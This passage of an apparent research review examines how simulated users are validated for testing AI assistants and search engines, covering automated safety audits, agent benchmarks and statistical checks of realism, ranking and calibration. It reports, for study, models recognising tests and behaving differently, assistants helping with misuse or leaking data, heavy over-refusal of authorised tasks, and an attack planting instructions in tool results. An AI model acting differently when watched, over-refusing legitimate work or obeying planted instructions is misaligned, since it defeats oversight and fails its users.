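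Rewinding makes Petri efficient at finding failures, but the transcripts do not represent ordinary use. A transcript may include the message that worked and leave out several that didn't. Anthropic's announcement does not compare the auditor's messages with those of real users. In it, Anthropic calls the results very provisional, acknowledges that using current AI systems as auditors limits the tests, and recommends reading the transcripts as well as the scores. A transcript that shows an assistant doing something clearly dangerous is useful evidence however unusual the user was, but the average scores are harder to interpret.

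Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It publishes the results in a system card, the safety report that a developer releases with a new model. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, reports 2,300 conversations per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5. It was somewhat more willing to help with misuse and to believe users who said they had permission, but less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints.

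Comparisons like these are probably more reliable than the scores themselves, because every model faces the same scenarios, though not the same messages. They can still mislead if one model recognises the test more often than another. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in the newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis linked test awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts.

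Anthropic also tests for specific dangers in multi-turn conversations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about tracking people and running influence campaigns. Separate tests cover child safety and mental health, where the user may be vulnerable rather than malicious.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign aimed at simulated people. A version without the usual safety training scored high enough to suggest a serious risk. In the model's card, Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because scores on the test had stopped distinguishing between models and because the campaign's targets were simulated. The doubt about simulated targets also applies to a simulated user who becomes convinced of something false, although the targets in this test were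 not users of the assistant.

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model on difficult requests from real users of its live products and from human red-teamers, who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, and found the new model safer. In the system card, OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to manipulate in long interactions, a finding it bases on offline tests and on internal and external attempts to break the safeguards.

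Real requests have the advantage that people actually sent them. But a recording contains no answers to a new model's questions, so a person or program still has to write the later messages in a longer test. OpenAI also chose difficult requests, so the results don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Who the user is meant to be

Most safety benchmarks include a difficult user or an adversarial one, and several include both. A difficult user has an honest goal but is vague, impatient, mistaken or otherwise hard to deal with, while an adversarial user tries to make the assistant cause harm or break its rules.

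*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that carry out long tasks on a computer. One of its difficult users asks the assistant to buy theatre tickets for "the product leads" with "the card we used last time". The assistant finds several saved cards and no list of names, and it fails if it guesses instead of asking. Adversarial users split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces, or claim that the assistant has already agreed to something. A group of models writes all of the users' instructions before the test begins.

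| Benchmark | Who the user is meant to be | Where the user's messages come from | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Someone pushing the assistant to finish a task | A model writes up to four messages in response to events | A judge model labels the whole conversation unsafe |
| Chen and colleagues | A vague or mistaken user, or an adversarial one | Models write them in advance, and experts review them | A judge model finds a breach of criteria written for that case |
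| Feng and colleagues | An ordinary user, or an adversarial one | A model adapts them to what the assistant does | A program finds evidence of one specified harm |

Jia and colleagues call their simulated user an attacker and the share of unsafe conversations the attack success rate. These labels can be misleading, because the user in the permit office asks only for speed and could easily be an overworked colleague. An assistant that gives in to this user will also fail when no one is attacking it.

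Feng and colleagues' user model can use the record of the assistant's tool calls when choosing what to write next, whereas an ordinary customer such as Mei sees only the replies. This access is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but a real attacker might take much longer to discover the same failures.

Two earlier frameworks also combine simulated users with tools. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) has more than 350 tasks, with both benign and adversarial users, and connects the assistant to a real web browser, file system and messaging platform. Among tasks that gave an opportunity for harm, the rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini. In *HAICOSYSTEM* (2024), language models play both the users and the assistants in a sandbox cut off from real systems. The paper reports substantial risks at every stage of the interaction, but cautions against concluding that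 simulated users could fully replace people in red-teaming.

The reported rates vary widely. Jia and colleagues found that 47.1% of conversations were unsafe on average across 12 assistants. Feng and colleagues report attack success rates as high as 93.9%, but in that setting the attacker also planted instructions in the assistant's tool results, which a user normally can't do. All of these researchers chose scenarios in which something could go wrong, so the rates don't measure how often an assistant harms its users, and differences between them may reflect the scenarios more than the assistants.

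An assistant could also pass many such tests by refusing to do anything. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) measured this with pairs of tasks that use the same tools, one routine-looking but forbidden and the other risky-looking but authorised. GPT-5.5 was safe on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorised ones. The benchmark uses a single written instruction per task instead of a simulated user, but the result is a good reason to include ordinary customers with legitimate requests in any safety test.

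These benchmarks include quite a lot of human checking. Experts review every case that Chen and colleagues use. Jia and colleagues had people inspect a sample of the scenarios and independently check the judge's verdicts. This was necessary because GPT-5.4 had helped to write the scenarios, played the user and acted as the main judge, so it might have missed its own mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that human and automatic scores were within one point of each other in 91% of cases for helpfulness and 96.7% for risk, although this is a fairly loose standard on a scale from 0 to 3.

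These checks concern the scenario or the verdict. A reviewer can confirm that the request for theatre tickets is ambiguous and that the assistant should have asked for clarification. But the checks don't show whether anybody would make the request in those words, or how a real customer would react to the assistant's question.

### How this differs from a simulated searcher

Researchers can compare a simulated searcher with people by counting actions, but counting identical messages would be useless in a conversation, because two customers who want the same refund may not have a single sentence in common. Researchers have to measure similarity some other way, such as by perplexity, tone or the order in which customers give information.

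Mistakes can also spread more easily than in search evaluation. A simulated searcher who clicks on the wrong result doesn't change the documents, but if Mei agrees too quickly to a return, the assistant changes the order and she can no longer exchange the other items. According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), the simulated user in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, also has tools. An unrealistic user can therefore alter the environment directly. When a model makes up the tool results, as in Petri, the assistant may be reacting to an error in the environment rather than to anything the user did.

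The numbers in a simulated searcher, such as its reading speed, often come from measurements of people. Mei's brief has no numbers to fit, and nobody adjusted GPT-4's parameters to match the shop's customers. Replacing GPT-4 with a newer model would also change every customer in the benchmark at once. UserLM was trained on real messages, but they came from people using a general chatbot. An evaluator therefore has to compare Mei with real customers to find out whether she behaves enough like them.

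## When does a simulated user count as valid?

Whether Mei Davis, the simulated customer, behaves enough like a real one depends on what the evaluator wants to learn from her. A shop choosing between two versions of its assistant only needs her conversations to show which version is better. A shop that has promised its assistant will leak at most one address per thousand conversations needs her to cause leaks about as often as real customers do, which is much harder.

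Researchers judge simulated users by three standards. Behavioural realism is how closely a simulated user's actions resemble those of real users. Ranking validity is whether simulated users produce the same ranking of systems as real users or another trusted reference. Rate calibration is whether systems succeed or fail at the same rate with simulated users as with real users.

A perfect copy of the user population would meet all three standards, since every measurement would come out the same as with real people, but an imperfect copy can meet one and fail the others. Zerhoudi (2026), in *SimEval-IR*, a toolkit for checking simulated searchers, describes the resulting confusion. One researcher finds that a simulated searcher's clicks match real logs and calls it realistic, while another uses a similar one to compare search engines and gets a ranking that differs from the one human assessors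 give.

### Behavioural realism

The simplest check is to count something, such as queries per session, and compare its distribution in interaction logs with its distribution in simulated sessions. A common measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x))

P(x) is the share of real sessions with the value x, Q(x) is the share of simulated ones, and M(x) is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If 40% of real customers and 80% of simulated ones give their order number in the first message, the result is about 0.12.

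This measure ignores how far apart the values are. If every real session has two queries, simulated sessions score 1 whether they all have three queries or all have thirty. The Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change in session length that would make the distributions match, is 1 for three queries and 28 for thirty. A third measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the two running totals. If 60% of real sessions but only 25% of simulated ones have ended by the second query, the statistic is at least 0.35.

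A simulated searcher could match the logs on every such count and still do things in an odd order, so Zerhoudi also turns each session into a list of 156 numbers. These record how often each kind of event occurs and how often each kind follows another. Maximum mean discrepancy and Fréchet distance then measure how much the set of real lists differs from the set of simulated ones.

Another approach is to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell real sessions from simulated ones. Its score, called AUC, is the chance that it rates a random simulated session as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the closer the score is to 0.5, the harder the simulated sessions are to tell from real ones. But a score can be high for a trivial reason, such as the simulated logs leaving the reading time blank. To guard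 against this, Zerhoudi trains one extra classifier only on which fields are present and another on shuffled labels, and reports the main score only if both extra classifiers score below 0.55.

In *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation*, Zhang and Balog (2020) gave a similar task to people. Crowd workers compared a conversation by a real user with one by a simulated user and guessed which was which.

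The choice of measure can change which simulated user ranks first. In the Sim4IA contest, where teams tried to predict a searcher's next query, Gohsen and colleagues found that an entry based on hand-written rules came closest to the real queries. However, its ten guesses for each search were nearly identical, so the organisers added a score that penalises repetition. They still consider how to validate simulated users an open problem.

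These measures have a more serious weakness in safety testing because they are barely affected by rare behavior. Suppose one customer in fifty thousand asks for a stranger's address, and no simulated customer does. The two distributions would be almost identical, and a classifier would have almost no evidence to tell them apart, yet the simulation would leave out the only customers who matter for the test.

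### Ranking validity

Zhang and Balog were comparing systems that recommend films in conversation. They wanted a simulated user to have consistent preferences, to follow the normal course of such a conversation, and to allow an automatic assessment that predicts how a system performs with real users. The first two requirements concern realism. They wrote the third as a condition on any two systems S₁ and S₂, where M is a measure of performance, U is the real users and U* the simulated ones:

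if M(S₁, U) < M(S₂, U), then M(S₁, U*) < M(S₂, U*)

Kendall's tau turns this condition into a score for a whole set of systems. A pair of systems is concordant if real and simulated users rank the two in the same order, and discordant if they rank them in opposite orders.

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Four systems make six pairs. If simulated users order five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A τ of 1 means the orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Swapping the best two systems lowers τ as much as swapping the worst two, although someone choosing a system to release cares far more about the best two. Zerhoudi also uses a version that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

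Balog and Zhai consider the ultimate test of a simulated user to be whether it predicts how systems perform with real users. They agree that when the aim is to compare systems, ranking them in the right order is often enough. Realism is a poor substitute for checking that order directly. Zerhoudi found almost no correlation between simulated searchers' scores on the classifier test and their ranking validity.

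### Rate calibration

The right order can hide large errors. Bernard and Balog, in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, give the example of two assistants that succeed with real users 10% and 20% of the time. One simulated user puts the rates at 5% and 80%, and another at 15% and 25%. Both get the order right, but the second is plainly more useful. They therefore propose a stricter condition for an assistant CA:

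|M(CA, U) − M(CA, U*)| ≤ ε

The evaluator chooses the tolerance ε to suit the purpose. In safety testing, the difference between the two conditions can determine whether a dangerous assistant is released. Suppose a company has four candidate assistants and will release only those that fail in at most 1% of conversations.

| Assistant | Failures with real users | Failures with simulated users | Should it pass? | Does it pass in simulation? |
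|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 2% | 0.2% | No | Yes |
| C | 4% | 0.4% | No | Yes |
| D | 8% | 0.8% | No | Yes |

All six pairs are concordant, so τ is 1. A company could use the simulated rates to correctly choose A as the safest of the four. But if it also relied on those rates to decide which to approve, it would approve all four, including one that fails with about one in every 12 or 13 customers.

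The right size for ε also depends on what is being measured. A tolerance of five percentage points may be reasonable for the share of tasks an assistant completes, but it would be useless here, because a simulated user that never caused a failure would be within five points of the truth for A, B and C. When failures are rare, the ratio of the two rates is more informative than the difference.

An average can also be right by accident. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that an assistant fails real users in 2% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If it fails simulated users in 6% of both, the overall rates agree perfectly at 6%. Expected calibration error, a measure that machine-learning researchers use to compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, can detect this. The evaluator sorts the tasks into bins by difficulty and averages the gaps:

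ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |real rate in bin b − simulated rate in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b and N is the total number of tasks. In the example, the gap is four points in each bin, so the error is also four points. This error matters when the mix of tasks changes. If 90% of next year's tasks are easy, the real failure rate will fall to 2.8%, but the simulated rate will still be 6%.

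### Good enough for what?

Participants in the 2021 Sim4IR workshop concluded that more research was needed to make simulated users realistic (Balog, Maxwell and colleagues, 2021, *Report on the 1st Simulation for Information Retrieval Workshop*). Bernard and Balog credit the same report with the idea that a simulated user need only be "good enough", and propose ε as a way to quantify this. What counts as good enough depends on the use.

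Training an assistant requires the most realistic simulated users. The assistant learns from the user's reply at every turn, so Bernard and Balog argue that a simulated user for training should choose its actions as real users would in the same situation. For evaluation, they want the assistant's measured performance with simulated users to be close to its performance with real users, even if the individual replies differ.

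Bernard and Balog tested whether the two aims coincide, using five collections of conversations on matters such as bus timetables and restaurants. For each collection, they ranked four simulated users by how closely each one's behaviour matched the collection and by how accurately each predicted the success rate. They used two measures of behaviour, which gave ten pairs of rankings. Kendall's tau was negative for six pairs, meaning that the two rankings tended to run in opposite orders. This is good evidence that the aims can conflict, but weak evidence of how often they do, because each ranking had only four entries and the formula that decided which conversations had succeeded used weights that Bernard and Balog call somewhat arbitrary.

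How accurate a simulated user must be depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Balog and Zhai recommend using simulation to narrow down a large number of designs before testing the best ones on people. A simulated user is good enough for that if it seldom eliminates the best design, even if it ranks the others incorrectly. Choosing the winner by simulation requires more accuracy. If every simulated rate is within ε of the real one, the order is certain to be right only for systems whose rates differ by more than 2ε.

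### Systems whose order is already known

All of these checks need data from real users, which may not exist. *An Exploration of Tester-based Evaluation of User Simulators* (Labhishetty and Zhai, 2021) proposes a check that doesn't need such data. It uses a tester, which is a set of systems whose relative quality the evaluator already knows, at least in theory. The simulated user searches with each system, and the evaluator checks whether its performance ranks the systems in the expected order. The success rate, F(S, T), of simulated user S on tester T is the share of search topics on which it does.

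The obvious problem is that the expected order may be wrong. In *RATE* (2022), Labhishetty and Zhai extended the method to estimate the reliability of the testers as well. A simulated user earns a high score by passing reliable testers, and a tester earns a high score if reliable simulated users pass it:

R(S) = Σ_T F(S, T) R(T) / Σ_T R(T)

R(T) = Σ_S F(S, T) R(S) / Σ_S R(S)

The calculation starts by giving every tester a reliability of 1, so each simulated user's first score is its average success rate. It then uses those scores as weights to rescore the testers, uses the testers' new scores as weights to rescore the simulated users, and repeats both steps until the scores stop changing.

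Labhishetty's doctoral thesis, *Models and Evaluation of User Simulation in Information Retrieval* (2023), reports an experiment with 47 TREC topics, six testers and four simulated searchers from the SimIIR toolkit. The careful searcher wrote queries of two or three words and clicked only on relevant results. The fallible one wrote similar queries but sometimes clicked on the wrong results. The third was also fallible but wrote one-word queries, and the fourth did everything at random.

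Each tester compared a standard ranking formula, BM25, with a variant. In four testers, the variant also used the searcher's earlier queries or clicks, so it should have been better. In the other two, the variant should have been worse because it ignored either how often a word appears in a document or how rare the word is across the collection. The table gives the success rates for four of the six testers, with the final reliability scores.

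| Engine expected to win | Careful | Fallible | One-word | Random | Tester's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that uses earlier queries | 77% | 74% | 81% | 2% | 0.77 |
| One that uses earlier clicks | 79% | 72% | 64% | 2% | 0.71 |
| Full formula, against one without word frequency | 34% | 38% | 36% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Full formula, against one without word rarity | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |
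| Simulated user's reliability | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.01 | |

The method easily picked out the random searcher, which scored near 0% instead of 50%, presumably because it found nothing useful on either engine and a tie counts as a failure. Labhishetty then added about fifty more random searchers to see whether they would distort the results, and the scores of the other three barely changed. An alternative formula, which rewarded simulated users for failing unreliable testers, failed the same test by giving the random searchers the highest score.

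The two testers with a weakened engine did not work as expected, and Labhishetty suggests that the full formula may not have been better for these topics and documents. The 0% for one-word queries probably has a simpler cause. With only one word in the query, that word's rarity multiplies every document's score by the same amount, so removing it doesn't change the ranking the searcher sees.

RATE is also limited by its design, because it measures agreement among simulated users and testers and doesn't have to involve real people. If several simulated users have the same fault, and a tester's expected order happens to favor that fault, RATE will raise all their scores. Simulated users played by closely related language models might well share faults. Labhishetty notes that an evaluator who has results from real users can use them as starting scores, which would help.

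In *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2022) applied testers to conversation and checked them with people. They made two weaker versions of a booking assistant by letting it remember only the last three messages or the last one. They made other pairs by removing search keywords or training data. Forty people talked to the versions, and their average satisfaction followed the expected order each time, although the two weaker versions in the keyword test were almost level, at 3.26 and 3.24 out of 5.

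Individual comparisons were much noisier. People put all three versions in the expected order only 41% to 44% of the time, when guessing would give about 17%. The best simulated user did so 33% to 40% of the time. Without the human figures, 33% would look like a serious failure, so an evaluator should measure how well people detect a difference before treating a simulated user's failure to detect it as a flaw. The evaluator should also compare averages over many conversations.

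### A known difference in safety

The shop can use the same idea to test whether simulated users can find safety failures. It makes a copy of its assistant and removes the copy's rule against giving out other customers' details. Simulated customers talk to both versions in the same scenarios, and a grader who doesn't know which version is which counts the leaks. If the copy leaks in 30 of 200 conversations and the original in 2, the simulated customers have exposed the difference.

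The results with weakened search engines suggest that, before using the copy, the shop should confirm in some other way that it is less safe, perhaps by having staff try to get an address from it. The assistant might refuse to give out addresses even without the written rule, because of its general safety training. In that case the simulated customers would find no difference between the copy and the original, and the shop would wrongly blame them.

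An even better pair, if one exists, is an old version with a fault that real users discovered and the version that fixed it, because the shop then knows that the difference matters to real people. The shop should also include partly weakened versions, since almost any simulated user might detect that a safeguard is completely missing.

Suppose the copy leaks when staff test it, but the grader finds no leaks to the simulated customers from either version. The transcripts will probably show why. Every customer may have asked only about their own order, like the searcher who never typed a second word. Or the grader may have missed a leaked address, so this kind of test checks the grader as well as the simulated user.

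Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient. If simulated customers can't find a leak in an assistant that is known to leak, it means little that they find none in the one the shop wants to release. But a script that demands a stranger's address in its first message would pass, and it would miss leaks from an assistant that gives addresses only to people who first chat pleasantly about a delivery. It also wouldn't reveal whether the assistant gives dangerous advice to a customer in distress. The shop can remove only the safeguards it knows about, but the failures it most needs to find may be ones that nobody has thought of. The test also checks only which of two assistants leaks more, so the simulated customers could pass every time and still underestimate both leak rates tenfold.

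### Which claim needs which standard?

Developers make several kinds of claim on the basis of simulated tests, and these need different evidence.

| Claim | Standard it needs | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Version B is safer than version A | Ranking validity | Simulated users correctly order versions that differ about as little as A and B |
| Failures are below a limit | Rate calibration | Simulated and real failure rates agree near the limit, for each kind of conversation |
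| This failure can occur | Behavioural realism, but only for one conversation | A person could have sent these messages and had this effect |

The first claim also depends on the mix of users. Suppose version A fails in 2% of conversations with ordinary users and 10% of those with adversarial users, while version B fails in 3% and 4%. If half of the simulated users are adversarial, B looks much safer, with a failure rate of 3.5% against 6%. If only 5% of real users are adversarial, A is safer, at about 2.4% against 3.1%. The simulation would then rank the versions incorrectly even if each kind of simulated user were perfectly accurate. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting a separate comparison for each kind of user.

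The second claim is the most demanding, but it allows simulated users to cause more failures than real users would. If they cause at least as many, an assistant that stays below the failure limit in simulation will also stay below it in use, although some acceptable assistants will fail the test. The evaluator still needs evidence that this holds for every important kind of failure. A simulated customer who is rude in every message may provoke more impatient replies than real customers do, but far fewer privacy breaches than a friendly customer who claims to be picking up a parcel for a neighbour.

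For the third claim, that a failure can occur, one transcript can be enough, even if the simulated customers are unrealistic on average. The evaluator only has to check that a real customer could have typed the messages and that the simulated user had no extra abilities, such as reading the assistant's tool calls or inventing their results. None of these standards is enough to show that a failure can't occur, because the next customer may type something that no simulated user has tried.

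## How well do simulated searchers and recommender users match real logs?

Researchers have compared simulated searchers with real ones on clicks, queries and the order of their actions. Most of these studies test the simulated searchers against logs of past behaviour, or against a set of search engines whose relative quality the researchers already knew. Very few check whether simulated searchers pick the engine that real people do better with.

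### Clicks

A click model learns its probabilities from an interaction log, so a small search service needs to know how many sessions to collect before using one. Breuer, Fuhr and Schaer (2023) measured this in *Validating Synthetic Usage Data in Living Lab Environments* by having click models rank search engines of known quality. They used logs from the medical search engine Trip for its 50 most frequent queries, each with at least 100 sessions.

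They fitted three models. The simplest ignores position. For each query, it sets a document's chance of a click to the share of times users clicked it when Trip showed it. The other two build on the cascade model, in which users read results from the top down. One, the dependent click model, adds a chance, varying by rank, that the user continues after a click. The other, a simplified version of Chapelle and Zhang's model, includes a chance that each document satisfies the user.

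The models had to rank five search engines from best to worst. The best two used the standard ranking formulas DFR and BM25. The third only counted how often the query's words appeared, the fourth ranked documents by length regardless of the query, and the fifth gave every document a score of zero. Human assessors' judgments confirmed this order. The engines' nDCG scores, which range from 0 to 1 and give more credit for relevant documents near the top, were 0.56, 0.54, 0.23, 0.07 and 0.00, so only the best two were close.

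Breuer and colleagues used each click model to rank five search engines by the click probabilities it gave their top 20 results, so an engine scored well if it returned documents that past users had clicked on. With 20 sessions per query, the simplest model ranked all five engines correctly, for a Kendall's tau of 1.0. The dependent click model averaged 0.43 and the simplified Chapelle and Zhang model 0.59. A tau of 0.43 means ordering about seven of the ten pairs of engines correctly. One likely reason the simplest model did better is that it learns from every session in which a document appeared, whereas the others discard documents below the user's last click. With 100 sessions per query, the more complex models worked just as well.

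A company with a good engine usually wants to compare small changes to it. To imitate this, Breuer and colleagues made 13 versions of one engine by mixing the DFR formula with ranking by length in different proportions. When ordering engines by click probabilities, the models needed less data for these versions than for the five different engines. Breuer and colleagues suggest that this is because similar engines return many of the same documents, so the models need clicks on fewer documents.

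Simulated interleaving gave the opposite result. In interleaving, a site mixes two engines' results into one list and counts which engine's results users click on. Breuer and colleagues mixed each engine's results with those of a fixed baseline. For each query, the engine that supplied the document with the highest click probability won. With 100 sessions per query, all three models ordered the five different engines correctly, but none could order the 13 versions, and most of the taus were below 0.6. The models could only separate versions better than the baseline from worse ones. A slightly better version won mostly the same queries as a much better one, so counting wins did not distinguish them. The assessors' judgments did, giving two neighbouring versions near the middle nDCG scores of 0.30 and 0.24.

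Click models also have no data on documents that the old engine never showed for a query. Breuer and colleagues used SPECTER, a language model for scientific papers, to reorder BM25's results. When it reordered only the top 20, the new order did better under all three click models. When it reordered the top 30 to 60, the click models gave conflicting results, probably because SPECTER moved up documents that had no clicks in the log. From the top 70 onwards, SPECTER again did better under all three, but the click models could not show how many results it should reorder. An engine that improves by finding documents its predecessor missed is therefore at a disadvantage in this kind of test.

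### Queries

Matching real queries is harder because people can word a search in so many ways. *Validating Simulations of User Query Variants* (Breuer, Fuhr and Schaer, 2022) compared simulated queries with ones people had written for 50 TREC topics. The eight people read a description of each topic and wrote up to ten queries for it, rather than searching for their own purposes.

One type of simulated searcher took its query words from the topic description, and another took them from relevant documents, as someone who already knew the collection might. Both combined the words in fixed patterns, such as keeping two words and changing the third. Breuer and colleagues also tried a new method that scores many possible word combinations and has settings for how closely the searcher sticks to the topic's words and to its own previous query.

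The eight people's queries had average nDCG scores between 0.38 and 0.50. Queries built from fixed patterns of words from the description scored at most 0.35, while the best patterns of words from relevant documents reached 0.59. Three versions of the new method scored between 0.38 and 0.48, about the same as people, but the simulated queries had few words in common with the real ones.

Breuer and colleagues then checked whether simulated queries put systems in the same order as real queries do. The systems were six settings of one ranking formula, and the real queries came from the only participant who had written ten for every topic. The new method's taus ranged from 0.47 to 1.0 for the first three queries on a topic and from 0.07 to 0.20 for the fifth, and were mostly negative for the seventh and eighth. They conclude that the method preserves the order up to the fifth query, which seems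 generous given the low taus for that query.

The researchers suspect that the later queries drift away from the topic. The simulated searchers also never saw search results, whereas people often pick up new words from what they have just read. It probably didn't help that the six settings were so similar, since a small change in a query could reorder them.

Other researchers have checked simulated queries in different ways. For *Validating Search Query Simulations*, Kruff, Bernard and Schaer (2026) searched four research databases and found 27 relevant papers on simulating queries, seven of which included no validation. They set those seven aside, added four papers they already knew of, and sorted the measures used in the resulting 24 into two main groups: how hard it is to tell simulated queries from real ones, and whether the two lead to similar search results.

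Kruff and colleagues then computed many of these measures on four datasets to see which ones overlap. Standard scores such as precision and nDCG had an average correlation of 0.77 with one another, so reporting five of them adds little to reporting one. Measures of how similar two queries are in wording or meaning had an average correlation of only 0.47 with one another, and 0.41 with measures of how many results the queries had in common. Kruff and colleagues recommend using measures from both groups. The 2022 study shows why, since its simulated queries looked realistic when judged by nDCG but not when judged by their wording.

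### Sequences of actions

An unusual order of actions can also distinguish a simulated searcher from a real one. *Simulating User Interaction and Search Behaviour in Digital Libraries* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) modelled about 480,000 sessions from Sowiport, a digital library for the social sciences. The log records 58 types of action, such as searching, viewing a record and exporting it.

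Several Markov models simulate searchers by choosing the next action at random, according to how often it followed the current one in the log. The basic model uses only the current action, so a simulated user behaves the same way after a fifth query as after a first. The conditional model also uses the number of queries so far and the number of actions since the latest query. Another approach used separate models for people who seemed to be exploring a subject and people who seemed to be looking for a particular item.

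A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant difference between real and simulated sessions for any of the models. This result was almost guaranteed, because the test compared how likely each action was to follow another, and the models' probabilities were taken from the log.

Zerhoudi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell real sessions from simulated ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Five types of classifier averaged 66% accuracy against the basic model, 58% against the two separate models and 55% against the conditional model. An automatic tool for choosing classifiers reached only 51% against the conditional model. Sessions from people looking for a particular item were easier to imitate than exploratory ones, presumably because they are shorter and vary less.

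These results show that a fairly simple program can produce a believable sequence of actions, but they are somewhat weaker than they look. Zerhoudi and colleagues penalized a classifier 10,000 times as heavily for labelling a real session as simulated as for the opposite error, which may have made it less likely to label any session as simulated. The classifiers also saw only the type and order of the actions, so a simulated searcher that typed nonsense and then opened irrelevant records could have passed as real.

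### Does a realistic searcher choose the right engine?

In SimEval-IR, Zerhoudi tested whether simulated searchers that behave more realistically are also better at ranking search engines. If they were, researchers could check a simulated searcher against a log and then trust its choice of engine. Zerhoudi compared four simulated searchers. Two used click models, one position-based and the other a dynamic Bayesian network. The third, the heuristic searcher, clicked according to rank alone and was twice as likely to click on the first result as on the second. Zerhoudi designed the fourth to resemble a language model. It looked further down the page, spent more time reading and wrote longer follow-up queries.

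To measure realism, Zerhoudi had each simulated searcher generate new clicks for real sessions from a TREC dataset and a log published by AOL, then tested whether a classifier could tell the simulated sessions from the originals. To measure ranking validity, Zerhoudi used the searchers to rank ten artificial search engines and compared the results with a ranking based on relevance judgments. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing.

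| Simulated searcher | AUC on TREC | Tau on TREC | AUC on AOL | Tau on AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Dynamic Bayesian network | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Heuristic | 0.75 | −0.07 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Language-model style | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

On the AOL log, the position-based and heuristic searchers were equally easy to tell from people. Yet the position-based searcher ordered 41 of the 45 pairs of engines correctly, while the heuristic one ordered only 24 correctly, about as many as guessing would. On the TREC data, the searcher that was easiest to recognise as simulated gave the best ranking.

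Zerhoudi ran each searcher six times on each dataset, making 48 runs. Across all of them, the correlation between the classifier's score and tau was only 0.09. Two other measures of realism correlated more strongly with tau. The difference in click depth, meaning how far down the list people click, had a correlation of −0.43, and Fréchet distance had one of −0.40. In *Beyond Conventional Metrics*, Zerhoudi and Granitzer had earlier proposed Fréchet distance for comparing sets of sessions. These correlations are negative because searchers whose behaviour was further from the log tended to rank engines less accurately. On AOL alone, both correlations were −0.75, but on TREC alone neither was significant.

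The ranking test gave similar results on two further collections, one in English and one in Chinese. The three searchers that responded to relevance had taus of at least 0.77 on all four collections, while the heuristic searcher never exceeded 0.20. Zerhoudi concludes that realism is necessary for ranking validity but not sufficient. The heuristic searcher clearly shows that realism is not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary is hard to reconcile with the TREC results, where the least realistic searcher did best.

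The correlations are less certain than they would be with 48 independent runs. Six runs of the same searcher on the same data are nearly repeats, so there are effectively only eight different cases. With so few, the correlations depend heavily on where the heuristic searcher falls on each measure of realism.

The way Zerhoudi set up the ranking test may also partly explain the high taus. The reference order comes from relevance judgments, and the three successful simulated searchers apparently used those same judgments to determine their clicks. The position-based searcher seems to have had a 55% chance of clicking on a relevant result it examined and a 5% chance of clicking on an irrelevant one. If it examined ten results from each engine, it would average 3.5 clicks on an engine that returned six relevant results and 2.5 on one that returned four. Over enough repetitions, its clicks would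 almost certainly rank the two engines in the same order as the judgments. Real people's clicks might not, because people can disagree with assessors about which results are useful.

The artificial engines made the task even easier. Zerhoudi produced them by mixing the true relevance of each document with different amounts of random noise, so they differed only in overall quality. Real engines have different strengths. One might be better with short queries and another with recent articles, in which case the correct ranking of the engines depends on what people search for.

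The language-model style searcher is also just a click model with unusual settings, and no language model generated its behaviour. Its tau of 0.96 is therefore not evidence that an LLM user agent would rank engines well, and Zerhoudi leaves that question open.

### Do people do better with the better engine?

Even if a simulated searcher matches relevance judgments perfectly, those judgments may not predict which search engine helps people more. In 2000, William Hersh and colleagues picked the ranking formula that most improved results on a test collection, then had people use it to find as many different answers to a question as they could. People did not do significantly better with it than with the ordinary formula.

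Andrew Turpin and Hersh looked for the reason in 2001. The improved formula did rank relevant documents higher for the queries people typed. But like the people in Smith and Kantor's study, those using the ordinary engine seemed to compensate for its weaker ranking, here by finding useful documents further down the list.

Later research qualifies this finding. In 2010, Mark Sanderson and colleagues showed people two lists of results side by side and found that they tended to prefer the list with the better test-collection score. Breuer and colleagues describe the literature as divided, with several studies in which better engines brought users no benefit and others in which the two kinds of measure agree under certain conditions. These results may be consistent, because someone can prefer one list and still finish the task just as well with the other.

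A simulated searcher with fixed habits, such as always reading ten results, will find less with a weaker search engine, whereas a person might compensate by reading twenty. The simulation would then exaggerate how much the better engine helps, even if it ranked the two engines correctly. Stopping rules that respond to the results can reduce this error if they match what people do.

### Recommender users

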